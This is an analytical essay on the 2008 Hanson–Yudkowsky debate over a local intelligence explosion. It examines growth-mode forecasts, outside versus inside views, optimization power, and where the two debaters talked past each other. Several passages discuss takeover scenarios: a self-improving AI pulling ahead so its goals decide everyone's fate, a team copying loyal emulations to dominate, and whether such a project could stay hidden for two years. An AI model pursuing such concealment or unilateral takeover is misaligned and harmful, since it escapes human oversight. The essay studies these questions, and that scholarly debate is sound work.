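# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on a local intelligence explosion, and where the two talked past each other

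## The debate and what counts as talking past

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They debated how artificial intelligence might come to surpass human beings. They argued mainly about how likely it was that a single AI system, controlled by one team, would improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world before anybody could react. Yudkowsky considered this a serious possibility, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. They still disagreed when they debated it in person in June 2011.

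Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length without settling their dispute, and both suspected that they were not answering each other. On 19 November 2008 Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he had "completely failed to communicate". Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had never thought he was getting through either. Two people talk past each other when one answers something other than what the other asserted, because their words, measures or questions differ. Whether that happened here depends on what each of them asserted.

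### The posts and the ebook

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, they supplied most of its posts until 2009, when Yudkowsky and other contributors moved to the new site LessWrong. Their first exchange came in June 2008, after Hanson had published posts on innovation and past jumps in economic growth. On 23 June Yudkowsky posted what he called a "down payment" on his own views, and Hanson replied the same day. The main debate began on 12 November with Hanson's post about an imaginary company whose tools improve its own tools, and ended on 15 December.

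MIRI collected the posts in a free ebook of about 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Excluding the postscript, it contains 27 posts by Hanson and 25 by Yudkowsky, plus two guest posts by Carl Shulman and one by James Miller.

The ebook can mislead readers about the order of the debate in two ways. Hanson's post *AI Go Foom* is dated 10 November, but it opens by quoting his 18 November post *Setting the Stage* and remarking that the passage had drawn no response, so he cannot have written it before the 18th. In a comment at the end of *AI Go Foom*, Yudkowsky explains why he would rather answer Hanson in a post than in a comment. The next two chapters are the exchange of 23 June, so readers will naturally mistake a text from June for the answer to one from November.

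The ebook's wording also differs from that of the original posts. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), called the editing "gentle but nontrivial", and one of the changes affects a disputed word. Yudkowsky's June post is *Optimization and the Singularity* in the list of original titles in LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, but *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in the ebook. Hanson used "singularity" for past events such as the arrival of farming, so the original posts are safer for working out what each of them meant.

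### Two forecasts

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind the debate in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and whether the gains stay inside one machine or spread through the world's laboratories and firms. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed on both questions.

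In 1996, when he was a teenager, Yudkowsky published a calculation that offers one simple way to fill the first gap. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time speed has grown without limit. Häggström thinks it a mistake to introduce newcomers to the subject with this argument, because it is easy to refute and they then conclude that the whole idea is wrong. Yudkowsky had dropped it by 2008. He no longer trusted the extrapolation of hardware trends, and he expected the main gains to come from better software.

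Yudkowsky argued that humans invent sciences and tools with brains whose basic design they cannot change, whereas an AI that understood its own source code could improve its design and so become better at finding the next improvement. Below some level of ability, an AI would be too weak to improve itself usefully. Above that level, each gain would help produce more gains, and the AI would go from unremarkable to far beyond everything else, perhaps within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky called this jump "foom". "Takeoff" is the more general term for the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a "hard takeoff" is a very fast one. The foom he had in mind was local, meaning that one system would pull away while the world around it carried on at its usual pace, and that system's goals would then determine what happened to everyone.

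Hanson expected a different machine to come first, the whole brain emulation or "em", which is a particular human brain scanned in fine detail and run as software. (In November 2008 he was still calling these "bots"; "em" appears in his comments by December.) *Emulations Go Foom* describes the race to build them from an investor's point of view. Once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail, but one succeeds and attracts a lot of money, though it is not much more than a year ahead of its nearest rival. Rivals learn from its success, the leader needs customers and suppliers, and ems that can be copied at will soon do most of the world's work. Hanson had written elsewhere that after the next great transition the economy might double in size every week to every month, but he described the whole economy speeding up together, with nobody taking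 it over.

Shulman objected to this story, arguing that the first team to build ems could copy a few loyal experts a million times, run the copies at high speed, and use them to dominate everyone else. Hanson doubted that early ems would cooperate so well, and pointed out that even twins fight. Shulman had granted Hanson his preferred technology and still disputed the outcome, so whether growth would be local is a separate question from what kind of AI comes first.

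### The seven agreements and the two probabilities

On 18 November, before the argument got properly under way, Hanson took stock. *Setting the Stage*, on pages 25 to 28 of the ebook, opens with seven things on which he and Yudkowsky "seem to agree":

1. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserves thought now.
2. There are two feasible routes to it. People could write it by hand, using a few big insights and many little ones, or they could emulate real human brains.
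3. It will more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far does not strongly point to the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of whatever they say.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
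6. Long-run historical trends hint at what is coming, but not strongly.
7. Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

The two agreed on a lot, and some of it is surprising. In points 5 and 6, Hanson accepts the power of deep insight and the weakness of trends, though it would be easy to remember him as the one who trusted trends and Yudkowsky as the one who trusted deep theory. If they differed there, it was about how far to rely on each in a particular case.

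The list is Hanson's, though, and he hedged it. Only one of the comments printed under the post is from Yudkowsky, and in it he neither accepts nor rejects the seven points. He says that Hanson gives him too much credit, since the intelligence explosion was Good's idea and many other AI researchers believe something similar.

Hanson then turned to their differences. He called their disagreement about which route would succeed first modest. He thought emulation was more likely, while Yudkowsky thought hand-coding was. Hanson relied on projections that put emulation about two to six decades away, and on the opinion of most older AI researchers that success with hand-written AI was many decades off. He wrote that their "largest disagreement" was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this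 chance at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

The gap is wider than it may look. A probability under 1% means odds longer than 99 to 1 against, while one over 10% means odds shorter than 9 to 1 against. The two men's odds therefore differ by a factor of more than eleven, and possibly by much more, since "over 10%" sets only a minimum. The figure for Yudkowsky is Hanson's estimate, but Yudkowsky's own statements support the claim that he gave the higher probability. When he listed his positions on 11 December, he stated without qualification that an AI which reaches a certain point in its development becomes able to improve itself and undergoes a vast increase in capability.

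### Words, framings and facts

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping it between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so distinguishing the two meanings leaves them nothing to argue about.

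Because it is often hard to say exactly what one means by a word, Chalmers recommends a method that does not require it. The parties stop using the contested word and see whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. People arguing about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is substantive. But if people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it may be hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they disagree on.

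The ban alone can miss a disagreement, as when a couple are looking at a flat and she says it is close to the office while he says it is not. If they drop the word "close" and find that both accept that the flat is three kilometres from the office and the bus takes forty minutes, their quarrel was about a word. They may still disagree over framing, that is, over whether to compare flats by kilometres or by minutes. If instead she expects the bus to take twenty minutes at eight in the morning and he expects forty, they disagree over a fact, and one ride on a Monday would settle it.

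A claim is something that can be true or false of the world. A framing is the choice of terms, measures and comparisons people use to state their claims. For example, a bus trip can be measured in kilometres or minutes. Neither measure can be false, but minutes are more useful to passengers, and someone who thinks in kilometres may well underestimate the trip. Two framings can therefore coexist until they lead people to different forecasts. To separate framing from fact, one has to not only ban words but also ask whether either party expects to observe something that the other does not.

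Chalmers offers his method as a rule of thumb, and three of his qualifications matter for Hanson and Yudkowsky. First, whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. Second, a dispute can be partly verbal, involving both a difference over words and a difference over the world. Third, agreement can also be verbal, when two people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Point 7 on Hanson's list may be an example of verbal agreement, since two days before Hanson wrote it, Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson was using "friendly" in a different sense from Yudkowsky's own.

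The method can fail when a language has no other words for the thing in dispute. This is unlikely here, since both men had plenty of other words for intelligence and growth.

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. The central dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is harder to dismiss this way, because Hanson stated it without "foom", "takeoff", "singularity" or "explosion". The one ambiguous word left is "suddenly". In *Stuck In Throat*, another post from the same weeks, Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean less than a week, and he found that speed the hardest part to believe. Yudkowsky wrote on 11 December that the argument did not require a foom within a week and that one lasting two years would be enough. If the two men had such different periods in mind, part of the gap between their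 estimates of under 1% and over 10% may come from the word.

But Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed when the period was fixed at two years. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of. They were disagreeing about a matter of fact, whether such a project could stay hidden.

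When it is unclear whether a dispute is substantive, Chalmers suggests asking what depends on the outcome. Hanson gave an answer for this debate on 15 December. He approved of Yudkowsky working on a local intelligence explosion even if its chances were rather small, but he objected that if enough people overestimated those chances, they would give the scenario attention that other possible futures needed more.

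The odds show that Hanson and Yudkowsky really disagreed, even if nobody can say exactly by how much. They do not show that the two answered each other's arguments, since people can disagree about a forecast and still spend a month answering claims that neither of them made. That they talked past each other is a hypothesis, which has to be tested separately for each disputed concept.

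## Past patterns or causal models

No one had observed an intelligence explosion, so Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to agree on what would count as evidence about one, and they could not. Hanson started from the long record of economic growth and the concepts economists use to explain it. Yudkowsky thought that record was a poor guide to an event with new causes, and preferred to reason from those causes. They argued about method from 18 November to 4 December 2008. They had had much the same argument on a mailing list in 2005, and they had it again in 2010.

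### The growth modes and the next doubling time

On Hanson's account of history, the economy doubles at steady intervals for a very long time, until some rare innovation shifts it to a much shorter interval. He calls each steady stretch a growth mode. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998, Hanson took 54 estimates of world output going back two million years and looked for a few modes that would reproduce them. He found three, which he named hunting, farming and industry. Before them he placed the growth of animal brains, since the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. (Brain size is not economic output, and Hanson warned that the two are not directly comparable.)

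He also needed a formula for the change from one mode to the next. If *x* is the output of the old economy and *y* that of the new one, his preferred formula for the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

With *a* = 1 this is plain addition. A larger *a* makes the change more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and *a* = 0.094 for industry, which means the industrial revolution was still under way when Hanson wrote. This affects the forecast. In the model, industry by itself doubles every 6.3 years, but the transition is incomplete, so total world output was doubling only about every 15 years.

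Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. The size of each speed-up is the ratio of a mode's doubling time to its successor's. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of these ratios gives three candidates for the next doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | 329 weeks divided by that speed-up |
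|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The candidates lie between nine and sixteen days. (Hanson printed 2.1 weeks where the table has 2.2, presumably because he worked with unrounded figures.)

Hanson gave general readers a wider range in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He put the last two speed-ups at about 250 and 60 times, and concluded that an economy now doubling every 15 years or so would, after another such change, double in "from a week to a month". That range doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time, which gives about three weeks when divided by 250 and about three months when divided by 60. A doubling time of 6.3 years gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to his range.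 But the factor of 60 comes from the drop in doubling time from farming's 900 years to 15, so Hanson seems to have combined two different estimates of how fast industry grows.

The choice of formula makes a much bigger difference. When Hanson added up four modes, the curve fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. This version has an extra mode between farming and industry, with output doubling every 58 years from about 1730, so the two most recent speed-ups are only about 15-fold and 4-fold. The next doubling time could then be from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to 4 years.

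Hanson also fitted both formulas to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred formula only 22-fold. The preferred formula's industrial doubling time, however, was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. The forecast of a few weeks therefore depends on choosing between two curves that fit two million years of data almost equally well.

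Hanson acknowledged that all this was tentative. "We would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue," he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, adding that it seemed pretty foolish to ignore them too. On his blog, he complained that the magazine had overstated his confidence by printing "I expect" where his last draft had said that such a change "may" follow. In the later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

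### What counts as an outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting a project. Forecasters who take the inside view think through the project's plan and particular obstacles, while those who take the outside view set these details aside and ask how similar projects turned out. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a thread on the extropy-chat mailing list, Hanson (2005) applied the distinction to technology, asking whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken.

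Yudkowsky replied that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. He wanted past cases similar enough to count as repeated draws from one source, and a reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison) so obvious that nobody had to invent it. Hanson had suggested taking all the events that somebody predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened, then counting how many came about and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who invents a class with an answer in mind will choose one that gives that answer, and might as well use predictions by people whose names end in N.

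Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when a useful record exists. He thought inside views fail so often that even a rough comparison with past cases usually does better, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

Hanson and Yudkowsky meant different things by "outside view". Yudkowsky used the term for predicting from a dozen near-identical cases, while Hanson used it for almost any disciplined comparison with the past. Hanson could therefore recommend an outside view for questions where Yudkowsky thought none was available.

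### The weak inside view

In *The Weak Inside View* (18 November 2008, pages 18 to 24 of the ebook), Yudkowsky argued that different kinds of problem call for different methods. When all the parts behave predictably, as in a moon rocket or a computer chip, engineers can calculate a result that nobody has ever seen. He called this the strong inside view. When a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people are habitually too optimistic, as with finishing homework, past cases are a better guide than any plan, so one should take the outside view. Neither method works for something new, because nobody can calculate how its parts will behave and people only argue over which past cases resemble it. For such problems he recommended the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly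 favours one side.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he would not have bet against somebody who extended the curve to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. Human engineers produce Moore's Law, and their neurons have run at the same speed throughout the record. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, they would do two years' worth of thinking in about a minute. Physical limits might still keep chips from improving every minute, so he concluded only that progress ought to speed up, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down instead. He thought it was a mistake in general to extend a trend past a change in whatever produces it.

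Yudkowsky then asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes stopped. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before, so its failure would bring him "only one or two bits of surprise". One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits is the surprise of two heads in a row. Hanson was therefore not relying heavily on fitting a curve to past growth. On this occasion it was Yudkowsky who spoke of indignation, but his claim was much vaguer, and one can reasonably be more confident in a vague claim than in a precise one.

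The two forecasts are also compatible. If the world economy doubled every two weeks, technical progress would certainly have sped up. Hanson's doubling times describe world output, so they cannot show whether the next burst of growth will happen inside one machine or everywhere at once. He must therefore have based his estimate of under 1% for a sudden takeover by a single AI on something else.

Part of that something is in *Friendliness Factors*, which Hanson posted two days earlier. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left their latecomers much better off. He attributed the difference mainly to information, which leaks from leaders to followers far more easily than it once did, in part because of shared standards. This explanation is causal, so on locality, the question that most divided them, Hanson was doing roughly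 what Yudkowsky recommended.

### The hammer and the hemlock

Hanson disliked the choice Yudkowsky offered between superficial comparison and causal insight. In June, Yudkowsky had used an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* as an example of bad analogy in *The Outside View's Domain*. In the argument, sleeping and waking come from each other, so life and death must too, and therefore the souls of the dead exist in Hades. Hanson objected at the time that this treated economists' studies of social change as equivalent to Plato's reasoning about the afterlife.

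Hanson gave a fuller answer on 19 November in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. An abstraction drops some details to bring out others, and which details to drop depends on one's purpose. To work out how hard a hammer strikes, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in bending. To decide whether to carry it in a tool kit, one needs its volume and mass, and to decide whether to hang it on the wall, its texture and colour. Comparing a hammer with a mask of the same texture and colour is silly for somebody packing a tool kit but sensible for somebody decorating a room, so no feature is deep or superficial in itself. Hanson claimed that studies of innovation and growth supply suitable abstractions for thinking about the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar.

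Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that the hammer examples missed the point. Hanson assesses the hammer directly in each of them, whereas he had grouped self-improving AI with farming to learn something new about it. Yudkowsky also asked how Hanson knew that volume and mass mattered for the tool kit. Hanson had probably pictured somebody packing it, and so had used a causal model to choose the abstraction before he began comparing. Anyone told about a thin pin ten feet long would immediately add shape to the list, because they can picture the trouble of packing it.

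Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to show the difference between two kinds of grouping. We can predict from the deaths of other people who drank hemlock that Socrates will die too. Or we can examine his biochemistry and predict that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen this happen. A reader complained that the example was unfair because the first prediction sounds like a five-year-old's and the second like a college graduate's.

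A bigger difficulty is that both predictions about Socrates are excellent for reasons that applied to neither debater's own case. The simple prediction relies on many deaths of creatures almost exactly like Socrates, whereas Hanson had three or four transitions, thousands or millions of years apart. The biochemist relies on long experience with organic molecules. Yudkowsky himself had written a day earlier, in a comment under Hanson's post, that causal modelling can handle an unprecedented thing if it consists of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". Nobody in 2008 knew the parts of a self-improving AI as well as chemists know molecules.

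### Whether a comparison needs a theory

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, after another writer had dismissed the intelligence explosion as one more belief in a coming new world, a class of beliefs that had allegedly never come true. Hanson's class of growth transitions leads to a very different forecast. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and showed how easy it is by offering a class of his own. He would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and draw the lesson that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking pathetic. Whatever happens, he added, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the cases in their class.

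Yudkowsky granted that the outside view works for homework. Japanese students in one experiment expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had finished earlier assignments one day before the deadline too. A forecaster with many such records can reasonably ignore a student's explanation of why this time will be different. In June 2008, Hanson warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was borrowing the authority of such experiments for a forecast based on four growth modes.

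Yudkowsky also mixed up the two models when he described Hanson's forecast. He listed doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, which come from the simple sum, but gave a next doubling time of one to two weeks, which comes from the other formula. The figures he listed give a next doubling time of anything up to four years. If he had noticed this, he would have had a better objection to the forecast than his claim that the cases were too different.

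Hanson thought the post was unfair because he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone, and had offered much more than a projection from past jumps. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said the real issue was how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to cut off discussion, but said the June 2008 post had done so. He proposed that they list the past events without labels and see how much they could infer about AI. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then look weak.

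Hanson's rule for choosing cases was to count an innovation only if it changed the growth rate of the whole economy, which excluded fire, writing and computers. Anyone with the figures can check whether an innovation qualifies, so this rule is better than choosing cases for the lesson they teach. But it cannot show that growth rates are the right thing to look at for AI.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that cheap machines able to do most human mental work would affect everything at once, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories could make these machines much faster than parents can raise human workers, and the machines' cost would fall as fast as that of computers. Yudkowsky was right that a causal view comes before the choice of cases, but Hanson had such a view, built from economics, a discipline with a long record.

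Even people who accept the same cases can read them differently. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that the fast growth of the last two centuries could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020) fitted an accelerating model to world output since 10,000 BCE. Most of the historical output figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range, but growth in recent decades has been steadier than the model predicts. The fit also implies that output will explode, most likely around 2047, which Roodman considers implausible.

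Someone who distrusts all of these theories can still draw a weak conclusion from the historical record, as Tom Davidson does in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that economists do not fully understand, so he gives some probability to it speeding up again and considers this alongside the results of causal models.

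### Whether an untested theory deserves trust

Hanson also objected to the weak inside view. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (3 December, pages 270 to 272 of the ebook), he wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent theories and concepts, and that people find out which ones are bad only by trying them on familiar things they know a lot about. A physicist who explains the great voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby before relying on it far away. By the same standard, Yudkowsky should not apply his own concepts to the remotest subject of all until they have proved useful on nearer ones.

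Yudkowsky asked which concepts, testable before humans existed, would have let anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Someone who follows Hanson's rule may therefore have no good forecast for the very kind of event the two men were discussing. But this does not show that the weak inside view would have done better. On 18 November, Yudkowsky had wondered how that view had fared in past clashes with extrapolation, and found it hard to think of a single case. The next day he wrote that, without hindsight, he would not claim to have guessed what the first replicating molecule would lead to.

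Yudkowsky replied to the demand for testing on 4 December in *Underconstrained Abstractions* (pages 287 to 297). He argued that fitting past data does little to support a theory if several others fit the same data. Moore's Law, for example, may describe progress in chips as a function of time, of the money invested in making them, or of the work of researchers who think at human speed. Past data cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because time, money and work accumulated together, but they lead to different forecasts once researchers run on the chips they design.

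Yudkowsky took another example from economics, a theory in which people form new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, *N* ideas allow *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, or 161,700 for a hundred ideas. The rest of the theory uses only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. A good fit to the data therefore supports that conclusion but doesn't test the account of where ideas come from.

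Hanson asked whether this meant that the whole field was useless or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. Hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades on the concepts Hanson used. He also pressed Yudkowsky on a point that biologists could check. Yudkowsky held that natural selection had not met diminishing returns in making bigger brains. His evidence was that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, when it might have needed to be a thousand times the size. Hanson called this far from sufficient. Yudkowsky did not know whether anybody had studied the question, and said his evidence was good enough for his purpose. Hanson's complaint was justified here, because Yudkowsky's forecast relied on a claim about the past and he had not looked for the literature on it.

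Yudkowsky did better when he held Hanson to Hanson's own standard. He read the paper on machine intelligence that Hanson had recommended as promising, and found that it treated Moore's Law as an external input and did not mention minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions one can add to a standard model before it stops being "vetted". Hanson explained that the simplest growth models represent labour by a single quantity that covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky answered that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, and that a hundredfold gain in speed must be worth at least as much as a hundredfold gain in numbers, since one can always use the faster computers to run more researchers. Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

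That exchange made more progress than most. Economists may have tested every component of a model without testing how someone combines them to forecast a world of artificial researchers. Hanson's forecast had fewer untested steps than Yudkowsky's, but its untested steps concerned the very things that would be new.

### Without the disputed words

The word "singularity" also caused trouble. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), Hanson wrote that he "basically" predicted one in the next century, putting the word in quotation marks. By 2008 he was using it for the past transitions too. Yudkowsky objected that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

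Yudkowsky's objection to the word "singularity" may puzzle readers of the ebook, because the editors kept the objection but changed the word in the surrounding text. In the original *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Hanson refers to "the previous major singularities" and Yudkowsky warns him against just expecting "this Singularity to resemble past Singularities". The ebook has "transitions" in both places. One reader of the original post remarked that "optimization process", Yudkowsky's own favourite term, was just as broad.

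Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the events Hanson grouped under "singularity" belonged together. The word made the grouping look natural, but banning it, as Chalmers would recommend, does not settle the disagreement. When Hanson offered "sudden growth speedups" instead, Yudkowsky was no happier and asked whether that was really what Hanson wanted to go with.

Less of the disagreement remains when the terms "outside view" and "surface" are banned. Much of it was verbal, because Hanson and Yudkowsky had different ideas of how similar past cases must be before the outside view applies. They also described the same choice differently, Hanson as one among abstractions and Yudkowsky as one between analogy and causes. They did talk past each other in the hammer exchange. Hanson was showing that there are ways to reason besides analogy and causes, and Yudkowsky answered as though the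 hammer example had to prove that AI belongs with farming.

Even without those words, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about evidence. Hanson thought that a few past changes in growth, interpreted using economics, tell us more about machine intelligence than a new theory untested on easier cases. Yudkowsky thought the reverse. They also made different predictions. On 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described what he believed Hanson considered the most likely course for AI. Many specialised systems would trade skills, and the whole economy would still grow at compound interest, but with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson's view, then listed that future among those his own analysis did not allow.

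## Economic growth and optimization power

Hanson and Yudkowsky both described the history of life as long stretches interrupted by rare changes, after which everything went faster, but they measured different things. Hanson measured population and resource use, which he called "realized capability", and left largely open which innovations had raised them. Yudkowsky was interested in the power of the process that had found the innovations. An event that looks large in one measure may look small in the other. Yudkowsky ruled out a merely faster version of compound growth because he was not tracking the economy, and he thought only his own measure showed why a machine able to redesign itself would break with the past.

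### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky set out his measure in the June 2008 post (pages 55 to 64 of the ebook). Optimization power is the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Hitting a target among possible futures is planning, and hitting one among possible designs is invention. Anyone who took a car apart and reassembled the pieces at random would almost certainly get nothing that rolls, let alone anything as good for travelling as the car. Relative to what a traveller wants, the car is extremely improbable, and a powerful optimizer regularly produces such improbable things. This improbability can be measured in bits. If one random arrangement in 1,024 is at least as good as the result, the process has done ten bits of optimization, and a car would take vastly more.

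Natural selection is an optimizer in this sense too, though no mind directs it. Yudkowsky called the things an optimizer improves the object level and the optimizer itself the meta level. In biology before humans, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction is on the meta level. A cat is much more complicated than the cycle that produced it. A cat's brain can learn, but what the cat learns is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to do the other's job. Humans were the first animals whose brains could invent almost anything and also pass their inventions on. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.

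A meta level is "protected" if the improvements it produces leave it unchanged. Genes for a better cat do not make natural selection better at improving cats. Likewise, scientific discoveries lead to others, but the brains that make them have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, could not rewire his brain to think by it. Yudkowsky compared such a process to someone leaping from island to island with legs that stay the same. The leaps bring larger and larger gains because good islands tend to lie near better ones.

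A few exceptions are cells, DNA and sex, which changed how natural selection works, and writing and science, which changed how people think, though only shallowly compared with the brain itself. In a self-improving AI, no part that does any optimizing would be protected from change. Machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they do no optimizing.

Yudkowsky therefore told Hanson that he should plot optimization power going in against improved products coming out, instead of output against time. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. He expected a self-improving AI to go far faster than the monthly doubling Hanson forecast, and he thought it made no sense to forecast the same doubling time in both cases.

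This part of the argument rested on a misunderstanding of Hanson's estimate. He replied the same day, explaining that the estimate was unconditional, meaning it applied before anyone knew which innovation would come next, and that different innovations might well have different effects. In the same way, one can guess that an unseen stranger is about 1.7 metres tall without expecting children and basketball players to be that height.

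### A theory Yudkowsky did not hold

Hanson misunderstood Yudkowsky in turn, with more lasting effects. In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (23 June, pages 65 to 71), Hanson read him as claiming that how much an innovation speeds up growth depends largely on its level. On this view, a new kind of optimizer, such as natural selection or brains with culture, matters most, followed by changes to the workings of an existing optimizer, such as sex or writing, and then by object-level inventions. Hanson called this the "meta is max" view, a phrase from the title of a post he had published eight days earlier.

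Hanson then tested the ranking against history. One list of the main events in the fossil record dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria to 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.1 billion and many-celled animals to 0.6 billion. Hanson put perhaps two of these five in the middle rank and none in the top one. He admitted that the fossil record is poor, but he had better data for the recent past. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the ranking implied that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. He also thought Yudkowsky had the causes wrong. He argued that writing could not have brought about farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and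 places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

Yudkowsky commented that he was "being perhaps a bit overinterpreted". Hanson replied by quoting Yudkowsky's statement that once in a while a small change like sex or science reaches the meta level, and "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speed-up if past speed-ups did not come from such changes.

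Hanson had good reason to read that sentence as a claim about history. But he added the strict ranking himself, and Yudkowsky rejected it on 21 November in *Observing Optimization* and *Life's Story Continues* (pages 72 to 87). Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions, partly because he was no economist and partly because the connection seemed too complicated. In his view, some object-level innovations are huge because they open up many others. Between the first sexual animals and the first humans, brains kept improving while natural selection worked much as before. Changes to the meta level are rare because evolution cannot plan ahead. A mutation that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so.

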